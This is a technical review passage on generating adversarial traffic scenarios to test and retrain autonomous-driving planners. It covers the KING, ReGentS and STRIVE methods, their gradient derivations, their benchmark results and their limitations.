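The third cost, φ_road, sums a penalty over the corners of each adversarial agent's outline. The penalty grows smoothly as a corner approaches the edge of the drivable area, and becomes large at about half a metre. It needs to start before the edge because an on-or-off test for leaving the road would have no useful gradient.

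The weights λ and γ are hand-tuned. *Supplementary Material for KING* (Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues, 2022) lists separate values for each number of agents, with γ between 20 and 23, and λ at 5 for two agents and 3 for four. In its tests with four agents, the search succeeded on 60.0% of routes using the first cost alone, 57.5% with the road penalty added, 66.3% with the penalty for collisions between agents added instead, and 78.8% with all three. Together, the penalties help the search succeed as well as making the traffic more plausible, because an attack that breaks the rules doesn't count.

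### A gradient in one dimension

Suppose a van travels along a straight line, and each step updates its position x and speed v as follows:

- x_{t+1} = x_t + v_t Δt
- v_{t+1} = v_t + a_t Δt

An acceleration at step t changes the speed from step t + 1 onwards. If the drive has T steps, T − 1 − t of them remain in which the changed speed can move the van. Each adds Δt × Δt metres for every 1 m/s² of acceleration, so

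∂x_T / ∂a_t = (T − 1 − t) Δt².

With 80 steps of 0.25 seconds, an acceleration of 1 m/s² in the first step alone raises the van's speed by 0.25 m/s. By the end of the drive the van is 79 × 0.0625 = 4.9 metres further along. The same acceleration halfway through, at step 40, moves it 2.4 metres, and in the last step it has no effect on the final position. (The Waymax equations also count the distance gained during the step itself, which would add 3 centimetres to each figure.)

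This formula follows from the step-by-step update that *ReGentS* (Yin, Khayatan and colleagues, 2024) uses to describe KING. If the van is ahead of the ego vehicle, the gradient points toward braking, and braking early will close the gap most.

The early steps have much larger derivatives than the late ones, so the search could leave the end of the drive largely unchanged. KING reduces this problem with Adam, a standard optimiser that divides the change to each number by the recent size of its gradient.

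### Leaving out the ego vehicle's reaction

The example so far assumes that the ego vehicle carries on as before. In a closed-loop simulation, the van's braking also changes what the planner observes, and the planner may brake too. The full derivative of the cost with respect to the van's actions a therefore has two parts:

dC/da = (∂C/∂s_van)(ds_van/da) + (∂C/∂s_ego)(ds_ego/da),

where s_van and s_ego are the two vehicles' trajectories. The first part is the direct path, which runs only through the van's motion model. The second is the indirect path. To calculate it, the optimiser has to work backwards through the ego vehicle's movement, its planner and the renderer, the program that produces the planner's image of the scene. KING sets the second part to zero.

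The accuracy of the direct gradient depends on how the planner reacts. Suppose the van is ahead and brakes by 1 m/s² in the first step, ending up 4.9 metres further back than before. If the planner doesn't react, the gap shrinks by the full 4.9 metres and the direct gradient is exactly right. If the planner slows down enough to recover 4 metres, the gap shrinks by only 0.9 metres. The direct gradient is then more than five times too large but still has the correct sign. Adam's steps hardly depend on the overall scale of the gradient, so the van still brakes harder in the next round. If the planner overreacts and drops back by 6 metres, braking widens the gap and the direct gradient has the wrong sign.

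An incorrect gradient can waste computing time but can't produce a false success, because each round simulates the planner's actual reaction and the search stops only when the vehicles collide. Hanselmann and colleagues expect the indirect path to become more important as planners get better at avoiding attacks. This fits the example, where a good planner's reaction cancels more of the van's movement. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) brings this path back for a camera-based planner by using a differentiable surrogate planner.

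#### Why the full gradient is hard to use

The indirect path also causes numerical problems. In the one-dimensional example, the effect of an early acceleration grows in proportion to the time remaining, but effects that feed back through a planner can compound with each reaction. If each of 80 successive reactions enlarged a small disturbance by 10%, the disturbance would end up about 2,000 times larger. *Gradients are Not All You Need* (2021) reports that the variance of gradients can grow exponentially with the number of simulated steps. Hanselmann and colleagues encountered exploding gradients when they included the indirect path, and had to cap the gradients that passed through the rendered image.

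Schnell and Thuerey (2024), in *Stabilizing Backpropagation Through Time to Learn Complex Physics*, give a more general reason for leaving out this kind of feedback. They trained neural networks to control physical systems, blocking gradients through the network's observations and keeping those through the physics. Physical laws usually limit how fast a system can change, so gradients through the physics tend to stay a manageable size. On three control tasks, a method built on this idea kept working as the tasks became harder, while the ordinary gradient no longer gave precise enough control. *Autonomous Vehicle Controllers From End-to-End Differentiable Simulation* (2024) describes a driving simulator that also blocks gradients through observations, although it is fully differentiable.

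The modified gradient may no longer be the gradient of any single cost function, and Schnell and Thuerey show that Adam can then circle a minimum without reaching it. This is probably less serious for KING, because the search stops at the first valid collision and doesn't have to settle at a minimum.

### Comparison with black-box search

To compare KING with other methods, Hanselmann and colleagues attacked AIM-BEV, a planner trained to imitate a rule-based expert. AIM-BEV receives an accurate overhead picture of the road and the surrounding vehicles, so it doesn't have to detect anything, and it outputs four points for the car to follow. The picture is differentiable, so the researchers could also test the full gradient.

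The experiments used 80 routes through junctions in four CARLA towns, each with one, two and four adversarial agents, giving 240 scenarios. Each search had 180 seconds on one graphics card. The last two columns give averages over the three traffic densities. The time to 50% is the computing time needed to find collisions in half of the scenarios.

| Method | 1 agent | 2 agents | 4 agents | Overall | Seconds per round | Time to 50% |
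|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KING (direct path) | 86.3% | 82.5% | 78.8% | 82.5% | 1.90 | 7.8 s |
| Both gradient paths | 81.3% | 76.3% | 80.0% | 79.2% | 3.26 | 14.1 s |
| CMA-ES | 67.5% | 75.0% | 62.5% | 68.3% | 1.40 | 8.2 s |
| Random search | 62.5% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 66.7% | 1.38 | 9.7 s |
| Bayesian optimisation | 63.8% | 68.8% | 63.8% | 65.0% | 1.73 | 14.3 s |
| SimBA | 60.0% | 71.3% | 61.3% | 64.2% | 1.38 | 15.8 s |
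| Bandit-TD | 37.5% | 30.0% | 21.3% | 29.6% | 4.43 | Not reached |

CMA-ES is an evolutionary algorithm that learns which combinations of changes work well. SimBA makes random changes and keeps those that improve the score. Bandit-TD estimates a gradient from repeated simulations.

KING found a collision in 198 scenarios and CMA-ES in 164. The 20% higher success rate than black-box search reported in the paper is a relative increase, equal to 14 percentage points.

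KING's gradients help mainly in the harder scenarios. CMA-ES reached the 50% mark almost as quickly overall, and slightly sooner with one or two agents. With four agents, where the search has the most values to choose, KING reached it in 6.4 seconds and CMA-ES in 9.4. Even random search took less than ten seconds, or about seven simulated drives, so AIM-BEV is evidently easy to crash in half of these scenes.

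Bayesian optimisation, the best method in AdvSim's experiments, did slightly worse than random search in KING's. KING searches over more variables than AdvSim, between 160 and 640, which makes it much harder to fit a statistical model of the score from about 100 simulated drives.

There is less evidence that the direct path is better than the full gradient. KING leads by eight scenarios out of 240, and with four agents the full gradient found one more collision than KING did. An earlier version of the paper reported 75.8% for the full gradient, which made the gap look twice as large. The full gradient takes 72% more time per round, so it completes about 55 rounds within the budget while KING completes 95. In a longer preliminary test by Hanselmann and colleagues, the two performed similarly after the same number of rounds. The direct path is therefore worth using because it is faster per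 round and works with simulators that can't be differentiated, not because it gives better directions.

More elaborate gradient methods didn't help. Newton's method, which also uses second derivatives, needed 317 seconds per round with four agents and couldn't finish one within the budget. L-BFGS, which approximates Newton's method with less computation, succeeded on 65% of routes.

Gradients have also sped up failure searches outside driving. *A Bayesian approach to breaking things* (2023) covers robotics and industrial control problems such as power grids. It reports that gradient-based sampling converged more than twice as fast as gradient-free sampling when a differentiable simulator was available.

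### Attacking a planner that uses cameras and LiDAR

Hanselmann and colleagues then attacked TransFuser, an end-to-end planner that uses a front camera and LiDAR. CARLA's graphics engine produced the sensor data, so gradients could not be computed along the indirect path. KING needed no changes because it could still use the positions of all the vehicles and the bicycle model that moved them.

KING reports collisions in at least 80% of scenarios with four adversarial agents for both TransFuser and AIM-BEV, although the comparison above gives 78.8% for AIM-BEV. On a set of busy intersections with hand-made hazards, each planner collided on only 17.5% of routes. KING doesn't report black-box results for TransFuser, so it is unclear whether gradients have the same advantage against a planner that relies on sensors.

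#### Six types of collision

An algorithm grouped the collisions that the rule-based expert could avoid into six clusters:

- The ego vehicle hits a car that cuts in, or runs into the back of one.
- The ego vehicle collides head-on with another car.
- The two vehicles collide while merging.
- An oncoming car and the ego vehicle collide side-on.
- The ego vehicle drives into the side of a car in an intersection.
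- Another car drives into the side of the ego vehicle in an intersection.

The first two were the most common, but the collisions were spread fairly evenly over all six. In one example, TransFuser failed to slow down for a car that had stopped inside an intersection. In another, AIM-BEV took a turn too wide and hit a car that KING had moved slightly away from the centre of its lane. CARLA's ordinary traffic stays close to lane centres, so AIM-BEV's poor steering had rarely caused collisions.

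Some of these failures come from basic limits of the two planners. Neither uses a sequence of images, and a single image doesn't show whether a car at a junction is waiting or moving. AIM-BEV also has no view behind the ego vehicle, which makes merging especially difficult. A driving stack that tracks other vehicles over time should avoid many of these collisions.

Newer planners still have trouble at junctions. In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) tested six learned agents and a rule-based expert in CARLA. They measured how often each agent drove through when there was room and stopped when there wasn't, on a scale where always stopping scores 0.5. The best learned agent, a later version of TransFuser, scored 0.60 and the expert scored 0.74. Even agents that reliably stopped at a blocked road rarely waited for a gap in oncoming traffic. The results suggest that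 AIM-BEV isn't the only planner that fails to give way, but they don't show how often KING would succeed against these agents, because the tests varied one factor at a time and didn't use an adversarial search.

#### Scenarios the expert could not solve

The expert failed to avoid a collision in roughly 20% of scenarios. For attacks on AIM-BEV with four agents, Hanselmann and colleagues report that 76% of the collisions were solvable, meaning that the expert could avoid them. Since 78.8% of attacks succeeded, about 60 of every 100 starting scenes produced a solvable collision.

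The expert predicts the paths of vehicles within 30 metres, looking one second ahead on ordinary roads and four seconds ahead in junctions, by assuming they will keep the same throttle and steering. If a predicted path overlaps its own, it brakes. It has no rule for swerving, so some of the scenarios it failed may have been solvable by steering around the other car.

The expert also drives slowly, aiming for 4 m/s on ordinary roads and 5 m/s in intersections. At 4 m/s, a car braking at 6 m/s² stops in 1.3 metres. AIM-BEV learned from this expert, so many of its collisions probably happened at low speeds, where braking slightly earlier would have prevented them. The results may not carry over to faster traffic, where a solvable attack has to give the ego vehicle much more room.

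### How realistic the attacks are

Unlike AdvSim, KING doesn't change each vehicle's starting position, heading or speed. Hanselmann and colleagues generated ordinary traffic to start from instead of using recordings. For each adversarial agent, they picked a route that passes near the ego vehicle's route and starts and ends 4 to 100 metres from it. The rule-based expert then drove the vehicle along that route. The optimiser therefore always has a vehicle that could plausibly reach the ego vehicle, which recorded traffic often lacks.

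The researchers also tested a search that moves a vehicle directly instead of changing how it drives. It randomly shifted the vehicle by up to one or two metres and turned it by up to 15 degrees, one or two seconds before the vehicle came closest to hitting the ego vehicle. This caused collisions on 43–61% of routes, and the expert could solve 48–66% of those collisions. At best, about a third of the starting scenes gave a solvable collision, compared with 60% for KING. Starting an attack a second before the crash leaves little time to respond, while KING can spread small changes over the whole drive.

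The three costs do little to make adversarial agents drive like people. They do not penalise an agent for crossing into the opposite lane, ignoring right of way or braking for no reason, provided that it stays on the road and avoids the other agents. KING's published failure cases include vehicles that move into oncoming lanes or make pointless lane changes, sometimes without coming near the ego vehicle. A penalty for leaving the lane centre would reduce this behaviour, but Hanselmann and colleagues warn that it might also exclude useful scenarios.

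Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025) include KING among optimisation methods that they say often produce physically implausible scenarios, in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment*. KING's bicycle model prevents a car from spinning on the spot, but it allows impossibly fast cornering because none of KING's costs limits sideways acceleration. Nie and colleagues also object to combining goals through hand-set weights, because these are hard to tune and fix a single balance between danger and realism. KING needs different weights at each traffic density, which supports this objection.

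Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) argue in *KG-ASG* that in scenes with several adversarial agents, methods such as KING often don't establish which vehicle is responsible for the crash. KING's first cost draws in only one agent at a time, but the road penalty applies to all of them, so other vehicles may change course as well. This makes it harder for a developer to work out what the planner did wrong.

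These experiments all used CARLA's artificial traffic. When Yin and colleagues applied the same gradients to recorded traffic, some vehicles swerved unrealistically and others hit the ego vehicle from behind.

### Fine-tuning on the attacks

Hanselmann and colleagues used the solvable attacks to train AIM-BEV further. They generated about 300 with four adversarial agents and set aside a fifth for testing, with no starting location in both sets. The expert drove through the remaining scenarios, producing around 8,000 examples from which AIM-BEV learned to copy its path. The original data had 91,000 examples. They mixed ordinary data with the attack data so that the planner would keep practising normal driving, and the best mixture was 60% ordinary data and 40% attack data.

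The second test used 82 short routes through intersections in Town10, a CARLA town that the researchers hadn't used for the attacks. Each route had dense traffic and a hand-made hazard in which several vehicles entered the intersection together.

| Extra training | Collisions, held-out attacks | Collisions, Town10 | Route completed, Town10 | Driving score, Town10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 17.5% | 93.9% | 86.7 |
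| Ordinary data only | 57.1% | 19.5% | 95.7% | 86.9 |
| Attack data only | 28.6% | 6.1% | 91.9% | 88.4 |
| Both | 28.6% | 8.1% | 94.4% | 90.2 |

On the held-out attacks, the collision rate fell from 100% to 28.6%. It started at 100% because the researchers kept only attacks that had made AIM-BEV crash.

Interpreting this result requires the control, in which AIM-BEV received more training on ordinary data alone and its collision rate still fell to 57.1%. The other vehicles' trajectories are fixed once KING has found them, so any change in the planner's driving style can make an attack miss. For example, if the retrained car reaches the meeting point one second earlier at 4 m/s, it will be 4 metres further on, roughly the length of a car, when the other vehicle arrives.

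Ordinary training thus accounts for 43 of the 71 points by which the collision rate fell, or 60% of the improvement. The attack data accounts for at most the other 29 points, which is still a substantial gain because it halves the collisions that remained after ordinary training.

Town10 provides better evidence that the planner became safer. These routes were chosen without regard to whether AIM-BEV crashed on them, so a slight change in timing is as likely to cause a collision as to prevent one. After training on the mixed data, collisions fell from 14 of the 82 routes to about seven, or 8.1%, whereas after training on more ordinary data the rate rose slightly to 19.5%. The expert's rate was 3.7%. The numbers are small, but the contrast with ordinary training suggests that AIM-BEV learned something from the attacks that applies to other traffic.

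Training only on attacks gave the lowest collision rate in Town10 but reduced how much of each route the car completed. Training on the mixed data gave the best driving score, which multiplies route completion by penalties for collisions and traffic violations. This score can be misleading on its own. Bulat and colleagues found that an agent that scraped past a blocked gap between parked cars could outscore agents that correctly stopped. In KING's case, the collision rate is consistent with the driving score.

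The benefit was less clear on Longest6, a set of long routes in heavy traffic that include rural roads and highways. Hanselmann and colleagues report that the driving score rose from 35.4 to 38.8, with standard deviations of 1.6 and 3.0 across repeated runs. They don't give a result for ordinary training alone, so the attacks may not have caused this small gain.

Like AdvSim, KING doesn't report a new search against the retrained planner. Such a search would show how many of the avoided collisions KING could cause again with slightly different trajectories.

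## ReGentS: what goes wrong with kinematic gradients on real traffic

ReGentS, by Yin and colleagues at the French laboratory Valeo.ai, adapts KING to recorded traffic, in which many vehicles are parked, waiting in a queue or following the ego vehicle. It adds three rules to prevent the swerves and rear-end collisions that KING produced in such traffic.

### Moving the search to recorded traffic

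In KING, Hanselmann and colleagues used one to four adversarial agents in CARLA. ReGentS takes its scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, with up to 32 agents in each, and simulates them in Waymax. Each recording lasts nine seconds, and Waymax uses the first second to set up the scene, which leaves 80 steps of 0.1 seconds. A scene with 32 agents therefore has roughly 5,000 acceleration and steering values, compared with 640 in KING's largest scenes.

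Waymax is differentiable, so Yin and colleagues could compute the full gradient, including the indirect path through the ego vehicle's planner that KING leaves out. Their comparison uses this gradient to test KING's objective in a new simulator, with and without the added rules, so it doesn't reproduce KING exactly as published. The ego vehicle's planner is a version of AIM-BEV that they retrained on Waymo data.

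The recordings contain positions and speeds, but the search needs accelerations and steering. Yin and colleagues recover these by running a bicycle model backwards. Fu and colleagues give Waymax's formulas for this:

- a = (v′ − v) / Δt
- κ = (η′ − θ) / (v Δt + ½ a Δt²)

Here v and v′ are the speeds at two consecutive steps, θ is the vehicle's heading at the first, and η′ is its direction of travel at the second. The second fraction's denominator is the distance covered during the step, so the curvature is sensitive to noise at low speed. At 10 m/s a vehicle covers one metre per step, and an error of 0.01 radians in direction changes the curvature by 0.01 per metre. At 0.5 m/s it covers 5 centimetres, and the same error changes the curvature by 0.2 per metre, two thirds of the limit that Waymax treats as feasible.

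AdvDO smooths its recovered controls before attacking. ReGentS doesn't, and Yin and colleagues acknowledge that some of its starting controls may be noisy.

### What an averaged distance rewards

KING's main cost includes only the vehicle with the smallest average gap to the ego vehicle, so no other vehicle receives a gradient from this cost. The search then shrinks that gap further, so it tends to keep using the vehicle it selected first.

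In recorded traffic, the search's first choice of vehicle is often poor. Suppose a parked car is 12 metres from the ego vehicle on average, while a van approaches from 40 metres away, crosses the ego vehicle's path with 3 metres to spare and drives off, averaging 20 metres. The van is much closer to causing a crash, but the search selects the parked car because its average distance is smaller. Steering has no effect on a stationary car in the bicycle model, so the search first has to make the car pull out. Yin and colleagues show a similar case, in which the search keeps selecting a stopped vehicle instead of one turning at the junction.

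Averaging the gap over time also means that the optimiser can reduce it far more by turning the van back after a near miss than by turning the near miss into a collision. If the van misses the ego vehicle three seconds into an eight-second drive, 50 of the 80 steps remain. Bringing the van a metre closer in the one step where it nearly hits the ego vehicle lowers the average gap by 1/80 of a metre, while keeping it a metre closer throughout the last 50 steps lowers the average by 50/80. In one published example, a car is about to turn right, but the search steers it back towards the ego vehicle. Yin and colleagues point out that it would be simpler to optimise only the part of the trajectory before the car reaches the junction.

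### Why a vehicle ahead steers away

The acceleration gradient is sensible because it makes a vehicle ahead of the ego vehicle slow down and a vehicle behind it speed up. But the steering gradient can point the wrong way, and a short calculation shows when.

Measure all angles from the ego vehicle's heading, with left as positive. A van turns to heading ψ and then drives L metres in a straight line. At the end it is d metres from the ego vehicle, at bearing α. If the van had turned slightly further left, its final position would have shifted at right angles to its heading, by L metres per radian. Only the part of that shift along the line between the two vehicles changes the distance, so if the ego vehicle doesn't react,

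∂d/∂ψ = L sin(α − ψ).

If the van is in the lane to the left of the ego vehicle and driving almost parallel to it, its bearing is larger than its heading and the derivative is positive. The optimiser reduces the distance by turning the van right, towards the ego vehicle's path, as intended.

The derivative changes sign when the heading is larger than the bearing on the same side. With α = 2 degrees, ψ = 5 degrees and L = 10 metres, it is 10 × sin(−3°), or about −0.52 metres per radian, so turning one degree further left brings the van 9 millimetres closer to the ego vehicle. This happens because the van is driving away almost along the line that joins them, and a sharper turn means that less of its 10 metres goes in that direction. Although the distance falls slightly, the van is now leaving the ego vehicle's path.

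Yin and colleagues plot the steering gradient for a vehicle at different positions around the ego vehicle. The fault appears in a wedge ahead of the ego vehicle, and the difference between the two vehicles' headings determines the wedge's angle. The formula gives the same region, with α between zero and ψ.

The figure also shows that the sideways push grows after one update. In the example, if the van ends up 20 metres away, turning it by another degree raises its bearing by only about half a degree, so the gap between heading and bearing grows from 3 to 3.5 degrees and the derivative grows by about 17%. But if the van drives further than d after the turn, its bearing grows faster than its heading, and the derivative eventually changes sign and steers the van back. This may be one reason some vehicles swing left and then right, though Yin and colleagues don't analyse it.

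In this example, steering would barely bring the van closer. If the van braked and covered one metre less, it would be almost a full metre closer. However, both methods use Adam, so a weak but consistent steering gradient can change the steering about as quickly as a strong gradient changes the acceleration.

The fault can occur in ordinary traffic. Yin and colleagues note that noise alone keeps recorded headings from lining up perfectly. Bends also cause the fault. If two cars follow the same circular bend, the bearing of the car ahead is exactly half the difference in their headings, so the bearing falls inside the wedge. With a radius of 50 metres and 15 metres of road between the cars, the headings differ by 17 degrees and the bearing is just under 9 degrees.

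### Collisions from behind

For a van directly behind the ego vehicle, α is 180 degrees. If the van's heading is 5 degrees to the left, the derivative is L sin(175°), which is positive, so the optimiser turns the van right until it points at the ego vehicle. The acceleration gradient also makes the van speed up. Yin and colleagues consider it very unlikely that such a van will overtake, because the gradient cancels any turn away from the ego vehicle's track. The van will probably hit the ego vehicle from behind.

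A planner can learn little from this, because in dense traffic the ego vehicle has nowhere to go and there is no better action to copy. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) reports a similar problem in training by trial and error, where unconstrained attack generators tend to produce unavoidable collisions that make it harder for the driving policy to improve.

Some collisions from behind are still informative, for example when the planner brakes hard for no reason. Assigning blame afterwards, instead of excluding the vehicles behind, keeps these cases. Unlike ReGentS, *Optimization-Guided Diffusion for Interactive Scene Generation* (2025) counts collisions separately according to whether the ego vehicle was at fault. For a planner that holds its velocity constant, its attacks raised at-fault collisions from 8.0% to 17.3% of scenes, while other collisions fell from 10.4% to 6.3%.

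### The three remedies

ReGentS keeps KING's objective and adds these rules:

- **Cancelled steering updates.** If a vehicle spends more than a set share of the time steps in the faulty wedge ahead of the ego vehicle, the search stops changing its steering. It can still change the vehicle's acceleration. The rule applies only when the vehicle's heading and bearing are both within 22.5 degrees of the ego vehicle's heading.
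- **No vehicles from behind.** The search ignores any vehicle that spends most of the original recording in a 45-degree sector behind the ego vehicle. Yin and colleagues chose this angle by trial.
- **No static vehicles.** The search ignores every vehicle that stays still in the recording.

In one example from the ReGentS paper, KING makes the vehicle ahead of the ego vehicle swerve into a third vehicle, while ReGentS makes it slow down steadily. In another, excluding the vehicles behind the ego vehicle leads the search to find a merging collision instead of a rear-end one.

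### Results on 200 recorded scenes

Yin and colleagues tested both methods on 200 scenes. AIM-BEV collided in 51 of them before any attack, leaving 149 where a search could create a new collision.

| Measure | Original scenes | KING | ReGentS |
|---|---|---|---|
| New collisions, out of 149 scenes | None | 73 (49.0%) | 90 (60.4%) |
| Collision rate, all 200 scenes | 25.5% | 59.0% | 69.5% |
| Route completed | 88.1% | 73.7% | 71.1% |
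| Driving score | 74.2 | 56.2 | 50.8 |

ReGentS found collisions in 17 more scenes than KING, although its rules give it fewer vehicles to choose from and exclude the easy collisions from behind. This suggests that KING wasted many of its 500 rounds on the wrong vehicle or manoeuvre. But the difference is only about two standard errors, assuming the two sets of results are independent, so a larger test could give a noticeably different gap.

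KING's success rate is also well below the roughly 80% it achieved in CARLA, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the planner, simulator and starting traffic all changed. The definition of success also seems looser. KING rejected an attack if any adversarial agent left the road or hit another one, whereas the stopping condition in ReGentS requires only that another agent's outline overlaps the ego vehicle's. With the stricter definition, both success rates on Waymo data might be lower.

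The planner crashed in a quarter of ordinary scenes that a human had driven through, so many of the new collisions may reveal little about a competent planner. The simulation may have contributed to the crashes in ordinary scenes, because vehicles that the search hasn't changed repeat their recovered controls and don't react if the ego vehicle drives more slowly than the human did. Waymo describes the same limitation in Waymax's ordinary playback of recordings. The published code doesn't include the trained planner because the dataset's terms don't allow Yin and colleagues to release it. Anyone repeating the test has to train a new one.

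The evidence that ReGentS's attacks are more realistic than KING's is mainly a handful of example images. Yin and colleagues don't report how many of KING's 73 collisions or ReGentS's 90 involved swerving or a hit from behind. They also didn't have an expert drive the attacked scenes to check that the collisions were avoidable, as KING did. They suggest that the scenes would be useful for fine-tuning planners, but they didn't test this.

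### A larger test by another group

In *SaFeR*, Cui, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared ReGentS with their own method and three others on 1,000 Waymo scenes and 1,000 scenes from nuPlan, another large collection of recorded driving. They first replayed the ego vehicle's recorded path and counted collisions. Then they let a trained planner drive the ego vehicle and counted how often it avoided a collision.

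ReGentS caused collisions in 73.3% of the Waymo scenes and 61.7% of the nuPlan scenes. The reactive planner's success rates were 51.0% and 53.4%, respectively. The scenes where the planner failed may have been solvable, but its failures provide no evidence that ReGentS has eliminated unavoidable collisions.

Cui and colleagues also measured how far the distributions of the attackers' speeds and accelerations diverged from those in the recordings, where zero means identical distributions. ReGentS diverged the most of the five methods on both measures and both datasets. On the Waymo scenes, its divergence in speed was 0.259, compared with 0.161 for SaFeR.

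This test isn't entirely fair to ReGentS, because Cui and colleagues chose the attacking vehicle in advance, which gave the two rules for excluding vehicles little or no chance to help. They were also promoting a competing method, SaFeR. It picks each movement from the 20 that a traffic model ranks as most likely, and minimises the distance to the ego vehicle only while a learned estimate indicates that a collision is still avoidable. Without this condition, the reactive planner's success rate fell from 86.5% to 52.7%, close to the figure for ReGentS. SaFeR doesn't use kinematic gradients to choose movements, so minimising distance seems to produce hard-to-avoid collisions whatever the search method.

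### Whether the remedies remove the bias

The rules prevent some failures but don't remove their cause. ReGentS still averages distance over the whole drive, so it can still pull a vehicle back after a near miss. The search can also still stay with the first vehicle it selects, as long as that vehicle is moving and not behind the ego vehicle. Yin and colleagues identify a lack of variety in the attacks as another weakness, which none of the three rules addresses.

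Each rule also excludes some realistic dangers. A van in the next lane, 3.5 metres to the side, falls within the rear sector once it is about 8.5 metres behind. If it stays there for most of the recording, the search can't make it overtake and cut in, or test whether the ego vehicle changes lane in front of it. The rule against static vehicles excludes a parked car that pulls out, which Cui and colleagues present as an example of a useful attack.

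Cancelling the steering updates can make a vehicle turn in the wrong place. ReGentS stores steering by time step, so a van that brakes but keeps its recorded steering will turn too early. Suppose the recorded van drives at 10 m/s and starts to turn after three seconds, when it has covered 30 metres. If the search makes it brake at 2 m/s² from the start, it will have covered only 21 metres by then and will turn 9 metres before the recorded turning point. At a junction, that could put it on the pavement. The road penalty discourages this, but the search can reduce the penalty only by changing the van's speed.

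Changing the objective would address the cause more directly. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* draws the attacker towards the ego vehicle's predicted path and adds a term that makes both vehicles reach the meeting point at the same time. With this term, turning a van back after it has passed doesn't improve the objective. The term is still hand-written, as are the penalties that keep the attacker on the road and away from other vehicles.

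*RCG* (2025) learns the score from real crashes. Its developers used it to replace the hand-written scores in two existing attack generators that don't rely on KING's gradients. Planners trained on the resulting scenes had success rates 9.2% higher on average across seven tests. Nobody has reported a similar training result for ReGentS, so we don't know whether training on its more orderly attacks improves a planner more than training on KING's.

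## STRIVE and guided diffusion: keeping attacks close to recorded traffic

Each rule in ReGentS blocks one kind of implausible movement. A more general approach is to train a network on recorded driving and use it as a traffic prior, a model that estimates how likely a given movement is. The optimiser can then search for collisions among fairly ordinary movements. *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2021) presents STRIVE, a search of this kind. Several later methods use diffusion models, which generate trajectories by removing noise.

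### Searching among plausible futures

STRIVE's traffic model is a conditional variational autoencoder. An autoencoder compresses an example into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the example from the list. A variational autoencoder also learns a probability distribution over these lists, so a list drawn at random from it gives a plausible example. "Conditional" means the model also uses extra information, here the map and the last two seconds of traffic.

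In STRIVE, the list for each vehicle is a latent vector z of 32 numbers, which represents the vehicle's next six seconds. The model has three networks:

- The encoder turns a recorded future into a vector.
- The prior network receives only the map and the past, and outputs the range of vectors that would be normal for each vehicle.
- The decoder turns all the vehicles' vectors into accelerations, one time step at a time, and a kinematic bicycle model turns these into paths.

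Training minimises

L = L_recon + w_KL L_KL + w_coll L_coll.

L_recon measures how far the rebuilt paths are from the recorded ones. L_KL measures the gap between the encoder's distribution and the prior network's, and L_coll penalises collisions and leaving the road.

For a van on a slip road, one vector might decode into waiting for the ego vehicle to pass and another into merging ahead of it. STRIVE searches by changing these vectors rather than acceleration and steering directly. Vectors close to the normal range decode into ordinary traffic, whereas arbitrary acceleration and steering values rarely do. Searching over vectors doesn't make the search smaller, because six seconds of acceleration and steering at nuScenes' two positions per second would take only 24 numbers per vehicle.

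STRIVE keeps the two seconds of past movement exactly as recorded. Unlike AdvSim, it therefore can't move a van into a threatening position at the start, so it can't use many recordings. Rempe and colleagues drew 20 possible futures for each of 1,200 scenes and kept a scene only if some vehicle passed within 10 metres of the ego vehicle in a suitable position, which left fewer than 500 scenes.

### Two coupled searches

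STRIVE treats the planner as a black box, so it can't calculate how the planner's path would respond to a change in traffic. It therefore gives the ego vehicle a latent vector too, z_plan, and uses the decoded path as a surrogate planner. Each of the 200 rounds works as follows:

1. Decode all the vectors into trajectories.
2. Run the real planner among the decoded vehicles and record its path.
3. Adjust z_plan to bring the surrogate's path closer to the real one.
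4. Adjust the other vectors to bring a vehicle closer to the surrogate.

Step 3 minimises

‖Ŷ − Y‖² − α log p(z_plan),

where Ŷ is the surrogate's path, Y is the real path, and the second term lightly favours likely vectors. By the end of the search, the surrogate was on average 1.23 metres from the rule-based planner described below, less than a third of a car's length.

Step 4 minimises L_adv + L_prior + L_init + L_coll. The L_adv term draws an attacker towards the surrogate, L_prior keeps the vectors likely, L_init keeps them near those of the original recording, and L_coll discourages other collisions and leaving the road.

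Unlike KING, STRIVE can include an estimate of the ego vehicle's reaction in its gradients, because the surrogate's path depends on the vehicles around it. But the estimate reflects how drivers in the recordings react, and the real planner may react differently. With the surrogate, a scene with ten vehicles took six or seven minutes, whereas estimating gradients by repeatedly running the real planner took several hours.

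### Choosing the attacker and releasing it from the prior

The attack term is

L_adv = Σᵢ Σₜ δᵢₜ dᵢₜ², with δᵢₜ = exp(−dᵢₜ) / Σⱼ Σₛ exp(−dⱼₛ),

where dᵢₜ is the distance in metres between vehicle i and the surrogate at time t. The weights δ form a soft minimum, which gives most of the weight to the smallest distance. If the distances are 3, 5 and 10 metres, the weights are 88%, 12% and less than 0.1%.

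These weights are concentrated on one moment as well as one vehicle, so moments long after a near miss hardly count. This avoids the problem with KING's averaged distance.

STRIVE also sets a vehicle's weight to zero whenever that vehicle is behind the ego vehicle. Rempe and colleagues added another penalty because the search had found an indirect attack, in which a vehicle ahead braked, the ego vehicle braked too, and a third vehicle hit it from behind.

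The weights also control how strictly the prior applies to each vehicle. If γᵢ = 1 − Σₜ δᵢₜ, then the weight on vehicle i's prior penalty is

γᵢ × 1 + (1 − γᵢ) × 0.005.

The prior weight is about 1 for a distant vehicle and about 0.12 for a vehicle with 88% of the attack weight. It falls towards 0.005 as that vehicle becomes the only likely attacker. Rempe and colleagues lowered the prior weight for likely attackers because the training data contain no collisions. The prior therefore assigns a very low probability to any movement that leads to a crash, and a strong penalty made crashes hard to produce. The bicycle model still applies to the attacker, but the traffic prior is weakest for the vehicle whose behaviour most needs to be realistic.

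### Looking for an escape

Some of the collisions may be unavoidable, for example if two cars squeeze the ego vehicle between them. STRIVE therefore runs a second search that keeps the other vehicles on their attacking paths and changes z_plan until the ego vehicle avoids every collision, stays on the road and drives plausibly. The ego vehicle's new path covers eight seconds instead of six, so that it doesn't end where a crash is inevitable. If the search fails, STRIVE discards the scene.

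STRIVE accepts any safe path, not just the human driver's, so it can keep emergency-braking scenes that AdvSim would discard.

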